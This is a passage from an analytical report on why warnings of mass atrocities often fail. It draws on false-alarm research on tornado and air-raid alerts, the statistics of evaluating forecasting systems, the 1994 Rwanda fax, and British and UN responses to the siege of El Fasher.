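The calculation so far treats each warning separately. But if people stop responding after several false alarms, each false alarm also makes the next warning less effective. Most of the evidence on this "cry wolf" effect comes from weather and disaster warnings.

In early experiments by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, experimenters told participants to expect painful shocks and then canceled them. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* recounts that every false alarm made the warnings less credible. Something similar seems to have happened in Carnation, a Washington State town below a dam, where the evacuation siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming.

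Tornado warnings provide better data because there are so many of them. About 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, compared with 95% for the Early Warning Project's list in a single year. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

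In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of severe weather in their area and asked how they had responded to the warning, which casualty figures don't show. In counties with more false alarms, people were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. When a county's false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of a protective response were about 18% lower.

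*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Neither the actual share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one Trainor and colleagues found, so the two studies conflict. Both rely on people's own accounts of what they did. Trainor and colleagues surveyed people whose memories were fresher, but they did so before phone alerts were widely used.

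In both studies, people underestimated how often warnings were false. Residents in Lim and colleagues' surveys estimated on average that 39% of warnings were false, but the true figure for their counties was about 87%. In the earlier survey, almost two-thirds of respondents rated false alarms as very rare or nonexistent, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. This makes the cry wolf explanation harder to accept, because if people don't notice false alarms, something else about these counties may explain why their residents respond less.

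Many people don't resent a false alarm. Lim and colleagues found that respondents felt relief and gratitude when a tornado failed to appear, and 58% expected to be more likely to follow future warnings, while 38% expected to second-guess them. Trainor and colleagues found that people distinguished between a warning that was reasonable at the time and one that was never justified.

Reviews of the research disagree as well. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) concludes that false alarms generally don't reduce people's response as long as they understand the basis for the warning. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that warnings for hazards with many false alarms become less effective at prompting early action over time. Both support explaining why a warning went out.

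The largest study of actual behavior suggests that the number of warnings may affect people's response more than how many are false. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) tracked 17 million mobile devices through more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. People moved quickly after alerts in the first months of the war but much less by the summer. The decline was about the same in places with few recent false alarms as in places with many, but it was steeper where people had recently spent more time under alert. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that 8% to 15% of later civilian casualties could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at the start.

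Missed events damage trust too. In an online experiment described in Nautilus, participants saw a series of forecasts and then spent points on protection against extreme seasons. Those who received many false alarms spent less than those with accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whatever the forecast, because they no longer believed forecasts of safety. A government that reacted this way to surprise massacres would spread its attention over every country and gain little from a ranking.

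In 2011, a very deadly year for tornadoes, almost 80% of tornado warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Since 2012, US forecasters have put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms, as Lim and colleagues note. The share of false alarms has fallen, but forecasters also catch a smaller share of tornadoes and give less notice. It is uncertain whether this change saves lives. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and lead times affected casualties by about the same amount, so the gains and losses may roughly cancel out.

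These findings apply only loosely to atrocity warnings. The studies concern members of the public who have minutes to reach shelter, while atrocity warnings mostly go to officials who have months to act and whose options cost far more. A tornado warning also expires within the hour, so everyone can see if it was wrong. A forecast of a 5% risk over two years can't be visibly wrong in the same way, and an official who understands probabilities shouldn't count a quiet year as an error. The Ukrainian result may be the most relevant, because the Early Warning Project names many of the same countries every year, and officials could tire of the list even if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

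Fear of raising a false alarm may also deter people from issuing warnings. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks. They expected others to see them as alarmist and blame them for wasting resources if nothing happened. This was true for natural, technological and financial risks, so it is probably true for mass killing too. An analyst who believes a country has a 10% risk may keep quiet because there is a 90% chance of looking foolish. That would raise the threshold for warning far above the one given by the cost-and-loss rule.

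### Prevented killings count as errors

Some false alarms may be successes, in which the warning led a government to prevent a mass killing. In the first section's example, the list of 30 included two of the three countries with new mass killings, for a sensitivity of 67% and a precision of 7%. If a government acts on the list and prevents one of those two killings, the record will show one hit, one miss and 29 false alarms, so sensitivity falls to 50% and precision to 3%. If governments prevent both, the only recorded killing is the one the system missed, and sensitivity falls to zero.

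The record would look the same if the system had been useless and the two countries had never been in danger. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to know what would have happened without the warning. Comparing flagged countries where governments acted with those where they didn't is misleading, because governments may act where the danger is greatest or where success is easiest.

A fairer comparison would use countries just above and just below the threshold. The countries ranked 30th and 31st have almost the same estimated risk, so if being on the list leads to effective prevention, mass killings should be less common just above the threshold. But if ten countries on each side had a risk of about 1% a year, each group would have only about one new mass killing per decade, and the comparison would take centuries. Investigators can learn more from individual cases, for example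 by looking for evidence that a government had armed militias or drawn up lists of victims before it backed down.

Prevention can't explain most false alarms. Even if governments had prevented as many mass killings in flagged countries as took place there, the list would have contained about three countries in real danger each year instead of 1.6, and the other 27 would still have been false alarms. The true number of prevented killings is probably much lower, because warnings have rarely led to early action. Forecasters who describe their false alarms as successes should therefore have to show evidence for each one.

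### How long it takes to identify a better system

Suppose one system has a sensitivity of 60% and another 80%. The second misses half as many mass killings, which matters to anyone choosing between them. At two onsets a year, the first should catch six of the ten that occur over five years, and the second should catch eight. But the first has a 17% chance of catching eight or more, and the second has a 12% chance of catching six or fewer.

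Statisticians usually want a test that has only a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of finding a real one. To show that a system with a true sensitivity of 80% is better than a benchmark of 60%, the number of onsets needed is approximately:

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 42

At two onsets a year, collecting 42 takes 21 years. Comparing two real systems on the same events can take longer, because the weaker one's sensitivity is also uncertain. If their mistakes are independent, the comparison needs about 84 onsets, or 42 years. If the stronger system catches everything the weaker one does and more, about 20 years is enough. The Early Warning Project revises its model roughly every five years, so each version will probably be out of use before anyone can tell whether it was better than the last. For an event that happens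 once in a thousand years, collecting 42 cases would take 42,000 years.

No mass killing begins in about 166 countries each year, so one year of data is enough to estimate a system's specificity, the share of those countries it correctly leaves unflagged, to within about six percentage points. Critics can therefore say with confidence that a system raises many false alarms decades before its builders can show that it catches more mass killings than a rival.

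Models, like human forecasters, could be tested faster on more common events, but the same doubt applies about whether the skill would carry over to rare ones. At the historical rate Goldsmith and Butcher report, 168 countries would have about ten coup attempts a year, so it would take about four years to accumulate 42.

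## Whether decision-makers hear and believe a warning

A forecast can help prevent a catastrophe only if it reaches someone who can act and that person takes it seriously. Researchers disagree about why this so often fails to happen. Many think leaders knew enough about past atrocities but lacked the will to stop them. Others reply that the warnings were fewer, vaguer and harder to believe than they look today. The people who write warnings can improve weak ones, but that won't help much if leaders ignore clear warnings too.

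### Missing will or missing warnings

Both sides rely heavily on Rwanda. In January 1994, the UN commander there sent a fax that the Mémorial de la Shoah, a Holocaust museum in Paris, describes as very precise information about the coming genocide. *Preventing the Bloodbath* argues that prevention required intelligence, a means of intervening and political will. It argues that the UN had the beginnings of the intelligence and the means, and could have developed both if the will had existed. *Warning Without Response*, from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, similarly blames limited political will, institutional inertia and fragmented accountability for the failures of early warning in general.

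In *How to warn*, Meyer and Otto (2016) object that such accounts take the warning for granted. They distinguish warnings from signs of trouble. A diplomat who reports that a militia is training has passed on a sign. The report becomes a warning when the diplomat adds that a massacre may follow. To persuade anyone, the diplomat may also have to explain why the massacre would matter to the recipient and what the recipient could do about it.

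*Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) tests the usual explanation on four conflicts: Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. It examines how warnings fared in the United States, Britain, Germany, the UN, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, covering both warnings that rose through a bureaucracy and those that came from outside. It draws on interviews with officials who had received warnings and an analysis of what journalists and nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) had reported.

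Meyer, De Franco and Otto conclude in *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, the last chapter of their 2019 book, that earlier researchers counted too many warnings and exaggerated how persuasive they were. They say most official analyses of foreign countries were not presented as warnings. When they did contain one, analysts had often hedged it heavily or placed it inside a routine report, so a busy official could easily have missed a sentence that a historian who knows what happened can find.

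Intelligence scholars make a related distinction between failing to warn and failing to heed a warning. Proctor (2025), in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, reviews a book of 16 case studies that uses this distinction. In a "Type A" failure, an intelligence service does not detect or communicate a threat. In a "Type B" failure, policymakers receive the warning but do not act. Neither type clearly covers a warning that officials heard but had good reason to doubt. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, reportedly complained, "You warned me, but you did not convince me." The book's editors imply that an intelligence service has only a limited duty to convince, whereas Meyer and colleagues regard persuasion as the purpose of a warning.

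George and Holl (1997), in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, took it as agreed that preventive action has no chance without early warning, but argued that leaders need warnings that lead them to act. A correct ranking of countries is not enough by itself, because an official can't tell from it what to decide. Clionadh Raleigh of the conflict-data project ACLED goes further in an essay in the collection by Zapata and colleagues, arguing that it is more useful to know which armed groups are active in a violent place and what they are competing for than to learn that Somalia will be violent tomorrow, or that Botswana probably won't be.

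### What the UN knew about Rwanda

Rwanda's Hutu-dominated government had been fighting the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel army, since 1990. The two sides signed a peace agreement at Arusha in 1993, and the UN sent a peacekeeping force of 2,548 under the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire to monitor it. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Twilight Between Knowing and Not Knowing*, a UN special rapporteur had already called for further investigation into whether Rwanda was in the early stages of genocide. The force's mandate nevertheless did not mention protecting the population.

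*The Rwanda "Genocide Fax"* (Dobbs, 2014) reconstructs what happened next from UN cables and evidence that a war crimes tribunal later collected. On January 10, 1994, Dallaire's officers met Jean-Pierre Turatsinze, who said he was a senior trainer in the Interahamwe, the ruling party's militia. He said he had orders to register all Tutsis in Kigali, the capital, and that his men could kill up to 1,000 of them in 20 minutes. Dallaire's fax also described a plot to assassinate Belgian peacekeepers and members of parliament, according to *The US and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994*. Turatsinze offered to lead the peacekeepers to a cache of at least 135 weapons in return for protection for himself and his family.

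Dallaire faxed this to UN headquarters the same night. He mentioned a plan for the "extermination" of Tutsis, said he intended to seize the weapons within 36 hours and asked for permission to get the informant out of the country. He also warned that the tip might be a trap. The subject line, "Request for Protection for Informant", did not mention genocide.

Iqbal Riza, an assistant to the head of UN peacekeeping, Kofi Annan, drafted the reply, which went out under Annan's name and told Dallaire to do nothing until he had clear guidance. The next day Riza wrote that the raid was beyond the mission's mandate. He told Dallaire to avoid anything that might lead to the use of force and to take the matter to President Juvénal Habyarimana, whose party controlled the militia. Headquarters also refused to protect the informant.

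More evidence arrived over the next few weeks, but not all of it pointed the same way.

| Date (1994) | Source | Recipient | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 12 | French embassy in Kigali | French government | The informant's account is "serious" and "plausible" but could be disinformation to discredit the president |
| January 12–13 | Turatsinze | UN peacekeepers | Shows them about 50 rifles at the ruling party's headquarters, then weapons at three other places |
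| January 31 | Dallaire | UN headquarters | Both armies seem to be preparing to fight, and the peace agreement lets the UN help recover illegal weapons |
| February 2 | Belgian military intelligence | Belgian authorities | The information on weapons is neither "very reliable" nor "particularly useable" |
| February 2 | Dallaire and his civilian superior | UN headquarters | Request "determined and selective" operations to deter violence, and a UN radio station |

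On February 3, headquarters repeated that the force could monitor illegal weapons but could not take an active role in recovering them. A week later Turatsinze met the peacekeepers for the last time, then disappeared and joined the RPF. On April 6 an attack brought down Habyarimana's plane, and over the next 100 days the Interahamwe led the killing of at least half a million Tutsis.

The fax reached some governments but not others. Dobbs found that UN officials briefed the United States, Belgium and France about the emerging crisis. Lynch (2015) lists the United States, Britain and Belgium as the countries whose representatives in Rwanda learned the fax's contents, and reports that nobody gave it to the UN Security Council. The fax may not have circulated widely even within a government that received it. At a later conference on the genocide, one speaker said they had never known about the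 fax and were not sure that colleagues in the African affairs bureau had either.

### How hindsight changes the reading

Readers of the fax today know that the Interahamwe went on to kill Tutsis on an enormous scale, but in January 1994 the same evidence also fitted a return to civil war. The National Security Archive lists the French embassy's dispatch of January 12 under the subject "threat of civil war", and Dallaire reported at the end of the month that both armies were preparing to fight. After years of testimony, the tribunal's judges agreed that the army had armed and trained the militia, but they were still not convinced that the purpose was to exterminate Tutsis, as the informant had warned. They thought the lists of names covered only people the party suspected of working with the RPF.

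Turatsinze was also hard to trust. He falsely claimed that the army had given him commando training. His bosses suspected him of selling some of the weapons he was supposed to distribute. A leading opponent of the president had put him in touch with the UN. Turatsinze once offered to move guns from his own home to the party's headquarters so that a raid would find more there. His mother and wife were Tutsi, which gave him an honest reason to change sides but also made it odd that the militia would trust him with a plan to kill Tutsis. Dallaire later testified that he had acted largely on instinct and on information that nobody had yet corroborated.

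The tribunal pointed out that Turatsinze's predictions coming true does not prove that his information was reliable at the time. A fair judgment would also require counting similar reports that came to nothing. For example, if UN headquarters received 20 equally alarming reports from informants and only one was followed by a massacre, historians would write about that one, even though officials who doubted all 20 would have been right 19 times.

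*(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias*, the chapter on Rwanda in *Warning about War* (2019), argues that most of the sources cited as warnings did not contain one, and that they gave a more ambiguous picture than is claimed by people who blame a lack of political will. This is probably true of the record as a whole, but Dallaire's fax identified the likely killers and victims, estimated how fast the killers could act, and proposed a specific response. Within three days, the peacekeepers also confirmed that there were hidden weapons.

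The UN's replies suggest that persuasion was not the main problem. Riza justified the refusal by citing the mandate and the danger of using force, not by rejecting the informant's story. The recent deaths of UN and American troops in Somalia had left Washington unwilling to take risks. Telling Dallaire to confront the president with the information also made little sense unless headquarters thought some of it was true. Dobbs thinks Annan and Riza had reason to be cautious about an unchecked source. But a more credible informant would not have changed the mandate.

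Officials also did not have to believe that genocide was likely. Under the cost-and-loss rule in the previous section, a step that takes little effort or risk is worth taking even if the probability is low. The raid was risky, because it could have led to a battle that a poorly equipped force might lose. It might also have achieved little, since the killers mostly used machetes and other simple weapons. Showing the fax to the Security Council would have taken almost no effort. Protecting one family would have taken little, and it might have produced better evidence, because Turatsinze refused to show the peacekeepers his lists of Tutsis until he had protection.

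The project behind *Warning about War* has made its case about Rwanda with varying force. Duck of Minerva's *Conflict prevention and early warnings* (2011) reported the project's finding that nobody could have prevented the genocide, because valid warnings appeared only once the conflict was escalating. King's College London's *Improving early warning for preventive action by the European Union*, which describes the project's influence, says it is "plain wrong" to explain Rwanda by a lack of political will. The 2019 chapter is more modest, concluding that persuasive communication was no less of a problem than the will and ability to respond. The evidence supports the chapter's conclusion much better, since the fax came almost three months before the killing and those who rejected its proposals mostly gave political reasons.

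### What made some warners persuasive

King's College London's *More About Foresight*, which summarizes the project's findings up to 2011, separates four steps: officials notice a warning, accept it, give it priority and react to it. Success at each step depended mainly on who gave the warning. The most effective warners were senior officials who had recently been in the country and whom the recipients saw as one of their own, with similar politics and some personal connection. Next came journalists with a record of informed reporting who wrote for newspapers the recipients took seriously. The warring parties and NGOs such as the International Crisis Group had some influence, but less.

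The project found that warnings from NGOs and good journalists had considerably more impact than intelligence analysts' watchlists and other formal products. One reason is that officials have little confidence that anyone can predict violence, so they rely on people they trust rather than on methods. That is understandable when about 95% of the countries on even a good list will have no new mass killing in a given year. But it suggests that a ranking such as the Early Warning Project's will influence officials mostly through the ambassadors and reporters who cite it.

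However, journalists are an unreliable substitute for a warning system. At the 2011 presentation of the findings, Piers Robinson, who studies the media's effect on foreign policy, pointed out that insuring reporters in dangerous places is expensive, and that news organizations prefer to cover what is happening rather than what might happen. He also argued that journalists tend to question a war only after leading politicians have done so.

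Darfur is the book's example of a successful warning. *What Makes Individual Officials Persuasive Warners?* (2019) examines two officials who tried to draw attention to the crisis there in 2004: Andrew Natsios, who ran the US Agency for International Development, and Mukesh Kapila, the UN's coordinator in Sudan. Both had the standing to be heard, but their success varied over time and between organizations. They had to repeat themselves, find new channels when the usual ones failed and risk their careers. In an interview for Frontline's *Mukesh Kapila*, Kapila said that he alerted the Sudanese government, UN leaders and foreign ministries to little effect before going public, and that going public ended his career in the mainstream of the UN.

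Darfur was only a limited success. The Early Warning Project dates the start of the mass killing to 2003, so the two officials were persuading people that a disaster was already happening rather than predicting one. Doing so took months and ruined the career of a senior official in the country, so a forecaster who gives a 10% probability of catastrophe will find it much harder to persuade people.

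Six factors explain most of the differences between cases, according to Meyer and colleagues:

- how hard the conflict was to diagnose
- how much the recipient government had at stake in the country
- the skill and credibility of the officials who gave the warning
- whether a few respected outsiders were also pressing the issue
- how many other problems were competing for attention
- what policy the recipients already favored

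Warners can influence their own credibility and may be able to recruit outsiders, but they have little control over the other factors that affect whether decision-makers hear and believe them. A forecaster with excellent evidence may therefore fail because a larger crisis broke out the same week.

The advice on content is harder to follow honestly. The project's "perfect warning" concerns something the recipient values, compares the situation with a familiar case, fits the recipient's view of the world, and is specific and reasonably certain. But the most important warnings may be those that contradict that view. The project also found that warners tend to guess what officials want to hear and tell them that. In the Zapata collection, the anthropologist Victor Okorie gives an extreme example from Nigeria's civil war. Britain sent a team to assess conditions among the Igbo, but by Okorie's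 account the team never left Lagos and wrote a report that justified the Nigerian government's blockade.

The Early Warning Project gave Myanmar a 14% chance of a new mass killing when it ranked the country's risk as the highest in the world. Telling ministers that a massacre was coming would have been more persuasive than giving the true odds, but an analyst who did so in such cases would usually be wrong and might not get another hearing. Warners can partly avoid this problem by stating the evidence definitely, such as which militia has received weapons and in which town, and giving an honest probability for what will follow.

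The study can't show whether persuasive warners are also accurate, because all four conflicts it examines took place. It includes no case in which a trusted ambassador convinced a government of a danger that didn't exist. Two of the conflicts, Georgia and Ukraine, involved Russia and were not campaigns of mass killing, so the study's lessons about atrocities come mostly from Rwanda and Darfur. The interviews may also favor its conclusion, because officials who failed to act have a reason to remember the warnings as unclear.

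Some of its recommendations are still useful. William Shapcott, who ran the EU's intelligence hub until 2010, found it helpful to tell recipients in advance that a warning was coming and to mark which parts of a document contained it. The case studies in Proctor's review often recommend separate warning documents for the same reason. Chiara De Franco, who co-wrote *Warning about War*, adds in the Zapata collection that analysts and decision-makers should meet regularly to build trust. None of the governments and organizations De Franco studied had an adequate way of doing this. De Franco also cautions that a warning can come too early for an official whose agenda is full of current crises.

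### Why a larger threat may not feel more urgent

An official can fully believe a warning and still feel little urgency. The psychologist Paul Slovic, also writing in the Zapata collection, attributes this to psychic numbing, pseudoinefficacy and the prominence effect.

Psychic numbing means that people's concern grows much more slowly than the number of lives at risk. In laboratory experiments, the first life produces the largest change in feeling and each further life adds less, although saving 10,000 people should matter 10,000 times as much as saving one if every life has equal value. In some experiments concern falls as the number rises, which Slovic calls compassion collapse.

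Suppose an official's concern equals the square root of the number of deaths, multiplied by their probability. A current crisis certain to kill 100 people would produce 10 units of concern. A forecast of a 5% chance of 10,000 deaths would produce 5 units (5% of 100), although its expected toll of 500 is five times as high. The official who acted on the greater concern would deal with the current crisis and leave the forecast for later.

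Pseudoinefficacy is the tendency to help less after being reminded of the people one can't help. Helping someone normally feels good, but thinking about everyone else who needs help spoils the feeling, and in experiments many people then don't help even those they could. A list of 30 high-risk countries might have this effect on an official with the budget to help in two of them. Nobody appears to have tested this, but the possibility is a reason to present officials with one country and one decision at a time.

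When goals conflict, people tend to pick the option that does best on the goal that is easiest to defend, even if they don't consider that goal more important. Slovic thinks this tendency, called the prominence effect, explains why US governments that sincerely condemn genocide so seldom intervene, since national security is easier to defend than saving foreigners. Early in Syria's civil war, after some 80,000 people had died, President Obama acknowledged real humanitarian interests there but said the "bottom line" had to be America's security. His remark fits Slovic's theory, but it is equally consistent with Obama simply considering security more important.

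Slovic developed these ideas largely to explain the response to atrocities already under way, and says only that they are likely to weaken early warnings too. Experiments on individuals are also hard to apply to governments, which have staff and procedures that can correct for one person's feelings. If the mechanisms do operate, they should weaken early warnings more than crisis appeals, because the deaths in a warning are hypothetical as well as numerous.

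Slovic's remedy is to tell the stories of individual victims. The King's College project found that NGOs already rely too much on humanitarian appeals, and that these can even backfire early on with Western governments and international organizations. Both may be right, because a story that moves the public might not move a foreign ministry. Before a mass killing starts, there may also be no victims to tell stories about. Someone warning early may therefore do better to explain the problems the killing would cause for the recipient's own country, such as an influx of refugees or a wider war, because officials can easily defend acting for that reason.

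## Why believed warnings often lead to no action

Officials can accept a warning, worry about it and still do very little, as happened in 2024 and 2025 over El Fasher, a city in Sudan's Darfur region. The danger there was clear without a statistical forecast. The Early Warning Project holds the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a militia, responsible for the mass killing that began in Darfur in 2023. The RSF had surrounded El Fasher, the army's last stronghold in the region, and researchers were watching the siege by satellite.

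### The fall of El Fasher

The fullest public account of the warnings comes from Nathaniel Raymond, who runs the Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale's School of Public Health. He testified to British MPs in June 2026, and the transcript appears in the International Development Committee's *UK response to atrocity and conflict prevention* (2026). He blames the British government for failing to act, so this is one side's account. But Kate Ferguson of the charity Protection Approaches, who was lobbying the same officials, told the MPs that many of his dates matched hers.

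The warners focused on Britain because it drafts the UN Security Council's resolutions on Sudan. On May 15, 2024, Raymond told the Foreign Office that phones from RSF bases had traveled to Abu Dhabi, probably on a military flight. This pointed to support from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which denies arming the RSF. Officials asked whether the lab would publish the evidence. According to Raymond, the UAE was pressuring Britain, and the government wanted political cover before confronting it. When an MP asked in Parliament the next day about the risk of atrocities in El Fasher, the government expressed "grave concern" (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

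In June 2024 the Security Council adopted resolution 2736, a British draft that called for de-escalation around El Fasher and asked the Secretary-General how to protect civilians. Raymond's lab then saw RSF vehicles stop moving, and a confidential source told the lab that the UAE had ordered the pause. Tens of thousands of people, perhaps more than 100,000, escaped during the pause. Raymond thinks the attack resumed because the RSF and the UAE concluded that nobody would enforce the resolution.

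In September 2024 a fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council recommended an independent force to protect civilians in Sudan, according to ReliefWeb. In October the UN Secretary-General's *Recommendations for the protection of civilians in the Sudan* (2024) concluded that the conditions for a UN force did not exist. Its recommendations included monitoring an earlier promise by the warring parties and funding community initiatives. PassBlue's *Can Civilians Survive Sudan’s War Without a Protection Force?* (2024) reports that the drafting of the recommendations excluded the Department of Peace Operations, which runs such forces. In November Russia vetoed a further Security Council resolution on protecting civilians, which the other 14 members supported.

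British officials also chose a modest response that autumn. ICAI's *UK aid to Sudan*, a review by the country's aid watchdog, describes an internal paper with four options:

- an international mechanism to protect civilians
- protection work led by local people
- support for accountability and contact with armed groups
- more protection through humanitarian aid

The Foreign Office chose the last option, which the watchdog calls the least ambitious. It gave the Red Cross an extra £10 million, partly for protection. Staff told the reviewers that the overstretched country team could not manage a complex new program.

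Early in 2025 Raymond's lab warned aides to David Lammy, then foreign secretary, that the RSF threatened Zamzam, a camp near El Fasher where at least 500,000 displaced people lived. Lammy was visiting refugees in Chad at the time, accompanied by the international press. Raymond thinks Lammy should have described the threat on camera and promised consequences for the RSF and its backer. RSF fighters burned part of the camp soon afterward. They overran it in April, while Lammy was hosting a conference on Sudan in London.

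On September 26, 2025, the lab told British diplomats at the UN that the city was about to fall, because the RSF was trying to breach the last minefield. It also wrote a cable for one of them to send to London, asking for contingency plans for genocidal killing. Raymond believes the diplomat sent it but doesn't know. The year before, the Foreign Office had told the lab to give only one warning that the city was falling, and to give it only when it was sure.

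The RSF took El Fasher a month later, on October 26 and 27, after an 18-month siege. The UN human rights office documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days and thinks the full toll is much higher (UN Geneva, 2026). Sarah Champion, the parliamentary committee's chair, quoted an academic's "low estimate" of 60,000 deaths in three weeks (Champion, 2025, *Sarah Champion*). On October 30, when thousands of people were already dead, the Security Council condemned the assault and warned of a "heightened risk" of large-scale atrocities (Massoud, 2025, *UN Security Council condemns Sudan’s RSF for 'ethnically motivated atrocities'*).

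The British government seems to have believed the warnings. It drafted a resolution about the city, commissioned a paper on protecting civilians and asked a university lab for evidence it could use. But these measures were too weak to stop the RSF.

### What the UN found after Sri Lanka and Myanmar

The UN had already investigated two similar failures of its own. In 2012 an internal panel under Charles Petrie, a former UN official, reviewed the UN's conduct in the last months of Sri Lanka's civil war, when the army trapped several hundred thousand civilians together with the Tamil Tigers. An earlier UN panel had found that as many as 40,000 civilians may have died. UN staff in the country had collected casualty figures showing that government shelling caused most of the deaths they could verify, but senior officials were reluctant to publish them because they feared losing permission to deliver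 aid. The Security Council never put the war on its formal agenda. Petrie's panel called the UN's response a systemic failure and described a "culture of trade-offs", in which staff kept quiet about killings to protect their access to the survivors.

The UN responded in 2013 with Human Rights up Front, an initiative to make serious abuses the concern of all staff. In 2019 Gert Rosenthal, a former Guatemalan foreign minister, reviewed the UN's work in Myanmar up to and after the attacks on the Rohingya, and again found systemic failure. Some officials had favored quiet diplomacy and development aid, others had wanted public criticism, and nobody at headquarters had resolved the disagreement. Rosenthal held the organization collectively responsible and did not single out individuals.

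Three problems recur in Sri Lanka, Myanmar and El Fasher: officials stayed quiet to keep access or influence, the Security Council was divided, and it was unclear who should decide. The UN was much less silent about El Fasher, however. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said afterward that his office had raised the alarm for more than a year and that "our warnings were ignored", according to The New Arab's *El Fasher*. Thousands of people died there even though the UN had largely corrected the failure that Petrie's panel stressed most.

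### The people who pay are not the people at risk

The cost-and-loss rule described earlier assumes that whoever pays for a preventive step cares fully about the loss it would avert. But when a country acts to prevent atrocities abroad, its taxpayers fund the effort and its soldiers risk their lives to protect another country's civilians.

Suppose the officials in the earlier invented example valued prevention only a tenth as much because the victims are foreigners. Their threshold for monitoring would rise from 1% to 10%, for mediation from 10% to 100%, and for peacekeepers from 20% to 200%. They would not send peacekeepers even if they were certain that a massacre was coming, so better forecasting could not change that decision.

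British spending on Sudan is consistent with a low weight. ICAI reports that bilateral aid fell from £142.6 million in 2020–21 to about £31 million in 2022–23, the year before the war. Public pressure can raise the weight by making inaction politically damaging for ministers. Raymond contrasted the silence over El Fasher with the Save Darfur campaign 20 years earlier, when crowds in the United States and Britain demanded a peacekeeping force for the same region.

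Governments also neglect steps that cost almost nothing, so money can't be the whole explanation. Matthew Smith of the human rights group Fortify Rights told the same MPs that any member of the International Criminal Court could ask its prosecutor to investigate all of Myanmar, essentially by sending a letter. Forty-three members did this for Ukraine within days of Russia's full-scale invasion. When the MPs asked Baroness Chapman, the development minister, why Britain had not done it for Myanmar, she said she didn't know.

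### Ties to the perpetrator or its backers

Raymond says Britain failed to act because ministers put their relationship with the UAE first. The watchdog's review supports a weaker version of this. Foreign Office staff told the reviewers that diplomacy with Gulf states had to accommodate commercial relationships and regional security cooperation, and the reviewers concluded that such considerations had constrained Britain's political stance.

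Chapman rejected Raymond's explanation when MPs put it to her. She said about 12 countries were interfering in Sudan and that a government which publicly accuses one of them may lose any influence over it. She doubted that naming the UAE would have had much effect.

The pause of June 2024 is the best evidence on this disagreement. If Raymond's source was right, the UAE could stop the RSF and was sensitive to diplomatic pressure. This suggests that Britain had some leverage and gave up too early. But it doesn't show that a public accusation would have worked better, because the pressure came from a Security Council resolution that did not name the UAE. The officials Raymond spoke to also never specified what the UAE threatened to do in return.

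A clearer warning can achieve less when the governments receiving it have economic or political interests in the violence continuing. In the collection by Zapata and colleagues, Okorie argues that some do, although clear evidence would quickly move people with no political stake.

### Sovereignty

UN peacekeepers normally need the consent of the country they enter. A joint UN and African Union peacekeeping mission operated in Darfur from 2007, but the Security Council ended its mandate in December 2020. Its staff had left by June 2021, and Sudan's government took over responsibility for protecting civilians. A smaller political mission remained, but according to ICAI, Sudan's authorities and some Council members opposed giving it a larger role in protection. The political mission closed in February 2024, after the warring parties stopped cooperating and Sudan withdrew its consent.

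Sudan's government rejected the idea of a protection force, even though its army was defending El Fasher. Investigators had accused both the army and the RSF of war crimes, and foreign troops would have limited both. Russia defended its veto partly by saying that protecting civilians was the Sudanese government's job.

The Secretary-General may have been right that a UN force would have failed. It would have needed troops that no government had offered, and it would have faced a militia with drones and long-range artillery. Sovereignty is a much weaker excuse for not doing the other things that the people who gave the warnings asked for, such as putting pressure on the UAE, which governments can do without Sudan's permission.

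### Other crises

British ministers paid less attention to Sudan after its 2021 coup, in the years when prevention would have cost the least. The reviewers attribute the drop in attention partly to the fall of Kabul, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, cuts to the aid budget and the merger of two government departments. According to Champion, the Foreign Office received a public warning in November 2021, a year and a half before the war, that genocide was likely.

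Domestic politics also interrupted the response. Ferguson and a colleague wrote a list of people whom Andrew Mitchell, then a Foreign Office minister, could call about El Fasher. As they sent it, the prime minister announced the 2024 general election. Rules on what ministers may do during a campaign stopped Mitchell from completing several steps already under way.

A current emergency can also crowd out atrocity prevention within the same country. Food and medicine help people survive a siege but don't stop an army from entering the city. More than 30 million people in Sudan needed aid, and in 2024 Britain chose the option of adding protection to its humanitarian work. Ferguson said some officials had suggested it was inappropriate to discuss preventing atrocities alongside their humanitarian consequences.

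### No owner and no agreed response

Nobody has said publicly who chose the least ambitious option. Chapman, who became minister for Africa in September 2025, told MPs that ministers had picked the most ambitious option in every proposal on Sudan she could remember, and she asked whether this one had reached a minister. If it had not, officials made one of the most important decisions about El Fasher without any elected politician considering it.

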